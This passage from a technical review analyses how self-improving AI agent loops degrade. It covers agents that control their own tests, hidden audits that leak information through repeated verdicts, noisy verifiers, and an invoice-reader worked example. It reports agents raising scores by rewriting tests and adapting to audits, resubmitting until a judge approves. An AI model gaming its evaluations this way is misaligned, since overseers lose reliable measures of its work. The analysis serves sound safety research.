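TRACE, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, makes web-search tasks harder in a similar way. An agent explores beyond the original question to build a harder one, and the system checks that the solution can be reproduced. The answer must match a stored answer exactly. Reproducing a solution guards against impossible tasks, but a task could still have a second valid answer that the exact match would reject.

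### What each system holds fixed

| System | Who writes the test | What checks the test | What stays fixed | Target performance after long optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalAgent | A coding agent with written guidance | Whether it runs and gives meaningful results, and which evaluations experts prefer | The agents under evaluation | Not measured, because no agent optimises against the tests |
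| Veritas | A coding agent with rules and principles | Agreement with certified official verdicts | The official verdicts | Not measured, because the researchers prepared the attempts in advance |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A meta-agent that edits the evaluators | Human decisions, human grades or test results | The labelled examples, and the official evaluator within each epoch | Measured for code after one search per method, but not for papers or proofs |
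| CUA-SEE | Agents that write tasks and checkers | A separate agent that completes each task, plus human judgement of 400 attempts | The software, the skill categories and the validation rules | Not measured, because the agents never train on the tasks |
| TRACE | An agent that explores from an existing task | Whether the solution can be reproduced | Exact-match scoring | Not measured, because it only builds benchmark tasks |

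Only the Red Queen Gödel Machine puts the evaluator under pressure from an agent that is trying to score well. Iacob and colleagues describe their results as early and based on short searches. They expect the benefits to build up over longer runs but haven't tested that.

Longer runs would also make the anchor a less reliable check on the evaluators. The DeepSWE anchor resembles what the search produces, because both consist of model-written patches, and its rejected patches are near misses that pass 91% of the tests on average. The anchor for papers, however, contains only human writing. The more an AI writer adapts to its reviewers, the less well a reviewer's accuracy on human papers predicts its accuracy on that writer's work.

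Fresh labels from human experts would help, and few would be needed because checkpoints are rare. A search of 12,288 evaluations has only 14 checkpoints if they fall at powers of two. If experts judged 20 of the writer's latest papers at each checkpoint, the whole search would need 280 expert reviews. Those reviews would show whether a rising acceptance rate reflected better papers, and the system could use some of them to choose the next reviewer.

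## The conditions under which collapse is likely

Agent-written tests don't always collapse. Wei and colleagues' self-play system raised a model's scores on human-written benchmarks, while Pu and colleagues' loop without a validity gate destroyed the skill it was training. Six conditions recur in the failures.

| Condition | How it contributes to collapse | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
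| The agent under improvement controls which versions stay | It can raise its score by changing the tests | Good for one Atari game, thinner elsewhere |
| Nothing independent checks the answers | Mistakes earn the same reward as right answers | Good for long training runs in maths |
| Faulty tasks influence what the generator writes next | The share of faulty tasks can grow | Large effects, but from single runs of one small model |
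| The generator and solver share errors | Tests approve the mistakes they should catch | Good for fixed benchmarks, mostly indirect for loops |
| Many rounds use the same evidence | The loop adapts to the quirks of that evidence | Certain in principle, but few measurements of its size |
| Nobody can restore an earlier version | Later changes build on a bad one | Mixed |

None of the experiments covered so far varied all six in one system, so it is unclear how they combine.

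### How well a loop can tell good changes from bad

An agent that decides which of its own changes to keep needs evidence that looks different after a good change than after a bad one. Guo and colleagues state a limit on any gate that relies on such evidence. Let P<sub>+</sub> be the distribution of what the agent sees after a change that does no harm, and P<sub>−</sub> the distribution after a change that makes it worse. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, such as "at least 95 of the 100 tests pass". It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

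A gate rejects some results and accepts the rest. If R is the set of results it rejects, its false-rejection rate α is P<sub>+</sub>(R) and its false-acceptance rate β is 1 − P<sub>−</sub>(R). Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − (P<sub>−</sub>(R) − P<sub>+</sub>(R)) ≥ 1 − TV

The part in parentheses is a difference in the probability of a single event, so it can't exceed the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

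Suppose an agent's test suite passes after 95% of harmless changes and 75% of harmful ones, and the agent sees only whether the suite passed. The distance between the two pass rates is 0.2. A gate that accepts every passing version rejects 5% of the harmless changes and lets in 75% of the harmful ones. Rejecting some passing versions at random would not bring the sum of these two error rates below 80%.

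The bound doesn't give the size of the distance in any real loop. As Guo and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show that an agent's own tests are always uninformative, or that their hidden audit, SEAL, is the only remedy. The same inequality applies to an outside audit, which helps only if its results separate changes that help in real use from changes that hurt.

More evidence of the same kind can also help. If a test passes after 60% of good changes and 40% of bad ones, the distance is again 0.2. With 25 such tests, all independent, a majority vote brings both error rates down to about 15%. But tests that miss the same faults aren't independent, so adding more of them would help much less.

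The bound can't predict when a loop will get worse either, because that also depends on how many good changes the agent proposes. Suppose a good change adds one point of real performance, a bad change removes one, and the gate misjudges 40% of each. If half the proposals are good, ten proposals add 3 points and remove 2 on average. If only a fifth are good, the ten add 1.2 points and remove 3.2. A loop can therefore start to decline when the easy improvements run out, even if its tests haven't got worse.

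### Improvement fidelity

A gate needs what Wang and colleagues call "improvement fidelity" in *When Better Gets Worse*. This is the extent to which changes that look better on a test are also better in deployment, counting only the changes that the loop proposes. One way to measure it is the reversal rate, the share of apparent improvements that make deployed performance worse.

If a test measures every version to within ε, it measures the difference between two versions to within 2ε. When a test can be off by 3 points on each version, an apparent gain of 4 points could be a real loss of 2. Such a test is accurate enough for a loop whose early changes are worth 15 points, but not once the changes are worth 2 points each.

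Fidelity can also fall when the loop starts proposing different kinds of change. In the controlled simulations, errors and reversals became more common as the proposals moved away from the changes the researchers had used to calibrate the test. A developer who validates a test on edits to an agent's instructions therefore can't assume it will work for edits to the agent's memory or tools.

A third cause is that other people or agents respond to the new version. In a simulated poker game, the reversal rate was 2.5% when the response lasted one step and 51.7% when it lasted eight. This matters more for an agent that negotiates prices than for one that repairs code, because the other negotiators can change their strategy in response.

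Real evaluations usually take too many resources to run on every candidate. Wang and colleagues propose PIVOT-KG, a method that runs them on the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG and 0.0435 with a rule that spread the evaluations evenly. The benefit was also substantial in one poker game, but small in another and unclear in a third set of games. All the experiments were simulations.

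### How a hidden audit wears out

An agent can't rewrite a hidden audit, but it can learn something about the audit's contents from each verdict. Lu illustrates this with an audit of one task, drawn at random from a known list. Suppose the list has 1,000 tasks and each version of the agent can do only one of them. The first version has a one in 1,000 chance of passing. If each new version can do a different task, then after 999 rejections the next version is certain to pass, even though it is no better than the others and the audit has stayed hidden.

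A larger audit wears out more slowly. Suppose it has 1,000 independent items, each scored from 0 to 1. For a version written before anyone used the audit, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the average score being off by more than t is at most

2e<sup>−2000t²</sup>

Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/2000), or about 4.3 points.

Now suppose the agent has received 20 verdicts, each a plain accept or reject. Its next version may depend on the audit, so the calculation above no longer applies to it. But 20 verdicts can arrive in only 2<sup>20</sup> different sequences, about a million. If the agent's random choices are fixed in advance, each sequence leads to one next version, so there are at most a million versions the agent could write at that point. A margin that holds for all of them at once also holds for the one it does write. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them gives

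t = √((ln 40 + 20 ln 2)/2000)

which is about 9.4 points. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and an agent that isn't trying to exploit the verdicts may overfit much less.

The same counting shows how the margin depends on the way the developer uses the 1,000 items.

| Use of the 1,000 items | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One evaluation | 4.3 points |
| 20 rounds, accept or reject only, with the audit retired after the third acceptance | 7.4 points |
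| 20 rounds, accept or reject only | 9.4 points |
| 20 batches of 50 items, each used once | 25.9 points |
| 20 rounds, with the number of passes shown each time | 26.6 points |

Retiring the audit early limits how much information it leaks, because only 1,351 sequences of 20 verdicts have three or fewer acceptances. Showing the number of passes leaks more information, because each round then has 1,001 possible answers instead of two. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents usually ended up with worse programs when they could see the audit scores. Splitting the items into fresh batches stops the leak, but each batch is too small for precise measurement.

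These margins apply to one version's score. A gate compares two versions, and the difference between their scores on an item can range from −1 to 1, so every margin in the table doubles.

Lu cites *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) for the point that when developers reuse a benchmark and let earlier results guide later questions, the benchmark needs a separate argument for its validity. He adds that SEAL's audit needs such an argument too. Counting sequences provides one, but SEAL uses only a small set of games, so its margin would be much wider than in the example.

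Using fresh items for every decision removes the leak, but the loop can still wrongly accept a new version by chance. Lu shows that the risks of wrong acceptance add up over all the proposals the loop tests, including the ones it rejects. Twenty decisions with a 5% risk each can have a combined risk of up to 100%. Keeping the total to 5% means allowing each decision a risk of only 0.25%. Under Lu's acceptance rule with 1,000 fresh items, that raises the lead a new version needs from 7.7 points to 10.9, even with no allowance for differences between the test and real use.

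### Whether rollback is enough

Guo and colleagues' small pilot on Breakout suggested that rollback alone might prevent most of the drop in score, even when rejections were based on the agent's own tests. Programs without protection lost an average of 6.9 points between their best version and their last, compared with 0.5 points with rollback based on the agent's own tests and 0.4 with SEAL.

Their main Breakout experiment, which averages three runs for each entry, gives a different picture. The table shows the final game scores.

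| Model | Unprotected | Rollback judged by the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 21.6 |

Here rollback with the agent's own tests did no better on average than no protection. It helped two models and lowered the scores of the other three. The final programs in this condition passed at least 99% of their own tests, and a suite that gives nearly every version full marks will rarely reject one.

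The number of proposals could differ between conditions in this experiment, whereas the pilot kept it equal. The runs also varied widely, especially for Doubao. So the two results show that rollback isn't reliable protection, but not how much it adds.

### Noisy scoring on fixed tasks

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks can tolerate many scoring errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, the scorer sometimes reversed every test result for every attempt at a problem, so that right attempts looked wrong and wrong ones right. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with correct scoring.

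The model trained without errors scored 0.890. Performance was less than one percentage point lower when the scorer reversed up to 20% of the groups of attempts, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise (at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), and the researchers say their results don't establish a general threshold.

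Training still works because the errors partly cancel out. Reversing all the results for a problem reverses the training step. If this happens 20% of the time, the average step still points the right way, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal size. The scorer also draws new errors each time a problem comes up, so a problem that pushes the model the wrong way once will usually push it the right way the next time.

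Other kinds of error did more damage. With 10% errors, the model finished at 0.883 when the scorer reversed whole groups, 0.863 when it reversed single attempts and 0.852 when it reversed single test results. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the scorer with language model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for correct scoring. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both how often they made errors and what kind they made.

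Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of when scoring errors matter. They use Youden's index, J, which is the share of right attempts that the scorer rewards minus the share of wrong attempts that it rewards. In their simplified model of training on one question:

- if J is above 0, right answers eventually take over;
- if J is 0, training has no direction;
- if J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

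As long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. When half the attempts are right and both kinds of error are equally common, a scorer with a J of 0.2 slows learning to a fifth of its normal speed. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model and artificial errors, accuracy on new Python problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

J also equals 1 − α − β, so by the information limit it can't exceed the total variation distance. A distance of 0.2 would make many hill-climbing decisions wrong, yet it could still allow slow reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of right and wrong attempts at the same question, and a small average advantage for the right ones accumulates over many updates. A hill-climbing loop makes far fewer decisions, and each wrong acceptance replaces the whole agent.

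Weak test suites from real use also seem to leave J positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training on such suites didn't make wrong solutions more common in any of its three sets of experiments. But close to half of the leaked reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks. Training can therefore teach the wrong thing on some tasks even when the average result is good.

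One reason not to apply these tolerances to self-play is that Plesner and colleagues' artificial errors did not include permanently wrong answer keys. When a generated task has a wrong key, right answers never earn a reward and some wrong ones do, so J is negative for that task however often the solver practises on it. If 10% of the tasks have wrong keys and the rest are perfect, the average J is high, but those 10% always train the solver in the wrong direction.

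J can also change during self-play. Rad and colleagues note that the scorer's error rates may drift as the solver and scorer develop together, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment. A gate with a fixed leak can also admit a growing share of faulty tasks, which changes the task mix. The 40% leak that ruined Pu and colleagues' solver is the share of invalid tasks that the gate admitted. It isn't comparable with Plesner and colleagues' 40%, which is the share of groups with reversed results.

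### Whether collapse is the default

Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their survey, writing that collapse is the default in self-play when either task gating or the grounding of reward in reality fails. Pu and colleagues tested these two protections directly, and their results only partly support this conclusion.

An ungrounded reward alone didn't cause collapse. Removing only the gate caused collapse in Python but not in the artificial language, which can't produce ambiguous outputs. This suggests that a missing gate matters most where the generator can write tasks with no single right answer, as it can in most real work.

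The survey could still be right about longer runs, since agreement rewards eventually led to collapse in the maths experiments even though the problems were sound. Chen and colleagues are also more cautious elsewhere, concluding that loops with no outside evidence degrade, that practical systems don't have to run without it, and that nobody has established the minimum they need.

### Shared errors and fleets of research agents

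Errors shared by the generator, solver and judge are hard to remove by checking more often. Lu gives the example of a judge that wrongly accepts a certain bad answer 25% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote of three calls lowers the rate to 16%, but accepting the answer when any of the three approves it raises the rate to 58%. An agent that can resubmit until it passes is effectively using the second rule. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, neither the vote nor further calls will reveal it.

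Chen and colleagues describe two studies that suggest how such errors enter a loop. In one, a reward based on the model's confidence scored confident mistakes too highly, so training reinforced the errors the model was surest about. The other, CoSPlay, found that tests written by a model tended to match the faulty code the model wrote alongside them.

The choice of scorer matters a lot for fleets of agents that do AI research, because they can produce more results than people have time to read. If a fleet proposes training methods, software can train a model with each one and measure the result. Lu describes a benchmark that does this, AI4AI-Bench, which reruns every proposed method under a fixed evaluator that the agents can't see. A fleet could still adapt to that evaluator over many rounds, but it would gain nothing by describing its methods persuasively.

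A fleet that produces research proposals has no such test, and AI judges are the obvious substitute. SoundnessBench, by Chen and colleagues, contains 1,099 proposals drawn from conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models all tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. A judge with this bias accepts weak ideas even before any agent has learned to exploit it, and a fleet that keeps whatever the judge rates highly would probably make the problem worse.

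Judges can still be useful if their preferences don't determine the final score. SIFT, another system that Lu describes, has a model compare candidates in pairs to choose which ones get a resource-intensive evaluation, which then measures how good they are. If the judge in such a system favours a weak candidate, the main loss is a wasted evaluation.

### An example with early warning measurements

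Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amount, tax and due date in its accounts. Every night, an improvement agent rewrites the reader's instructions. A generator built on the same model writes 1,000 artificial invoices with answer keys, using the previous night's hardest ones as examples. The improvement agent can ask to replace any invoice it considers unfair, and it keeps the instructions that score higher. It also sees the reader's score on 400 real invoices that accountants have checked. The company saves every version.

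Only one of the six conditions is absent, since the company can restore an earlier version. The improvement agent controls acceptance because it can replace tests. Nobody checks the answer keys. An invoice with a wrong key is likely to look difficult, so the generator will tend to use it as an example for the next night. The generator and reader run on the same model, so they probably make the same errors.

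The 400 real invoices are a weaker safeguard than they appear because the loop reuses them every night. For one evaluation, their 95% margin of error is 6.8 points. After 30 rounds, it would be 17.5 points if the improvement agent saw only accept-or-reject verdicts, but the agent sees the full score, which widens the margin further.

The company adds three measurements that none of the agents can see. Two saved versions take each night's tests, and the company already knows from a separate set of real invoices which of them is better. Accountants check 100 of the night's answer keys, chosen at random. They also mark the reader's work on 200 new real invoices. The results might look like this:

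| Measurement | Night 1 | Night 15 | Night 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's score on generated invoices | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Lead of the better saved version over the worse one | 19 points | 9 points | −3 points |
| Wrong keys among 100 | 2 | 11 | 24 |
| Correct on 200 new real invoices | 80% | 81% | 74% |

On night 15, the reader's score has risen by 10 points and its work on real invoices shows no problem. But the better saved version's lead over the other has halved, a drop about four times its standard error with 1,000 invoices a night. The saved versions haven't changed, so the tests must have, and the key check points to one likely reason.

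By night 30, the tests give a higher score to the worse of the two saved versions. The reader scores 95%, but only about 76% of the keys are correct, so at least 19 points of its score must come from matching wrong keys. The generator and reader evidently share mistakes, such as treating tax as already included when the invoice adds it to the total. Accuracy on real invoices has fallen by 7 points since night 15, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the drop alone would be weak evidence.

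Pu and colleagues' experiments with leaky gates also suggest that a drop in outside accuracy is a late sign, because a small leak disturbed training while barely affecting test accuracy. They compared separate runs with different leak rates, so this doesn't prove that the signs appear in that order within one run. Their mixed average also hid the loss of the trained skill, which is a good reason to track each skill separately. For the invoice reader, that means reporting separate accuracy figures for amounts, tax and due dates.

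Some other measurements take almost no effort. The company can record how many proposals the tests reject, because tests that accept every proposal aren't selecting between them. If it adds a validity gate, it should also record the share of invoices the gate rejects. When that share rises, more faulty invoices also get past the gate and into the tests. Sorting the new real invoices by type would show how many belong to a type that the generator never produces.

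The reversal rate takes more data to measure because successive versions are so similar. If two versions get about 80% of invoices right, a difference of 2 points between them is twice its standard error only when each has processed about 3,200 invoices. Comparing versions ten nights apart is more practical, since the difference is likely to be larger.

None of these measurements test whether the task is still worth doing. Chen and colleagues warn of a failure they call frame lock-in, in which a loop keeps improving at an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. For example, if most suppliers switch to sending invoices as structured data, the invoice reader's accuracy on scanned pages could keep rising while it matters less to the company, and no test of invoice reading would show that.
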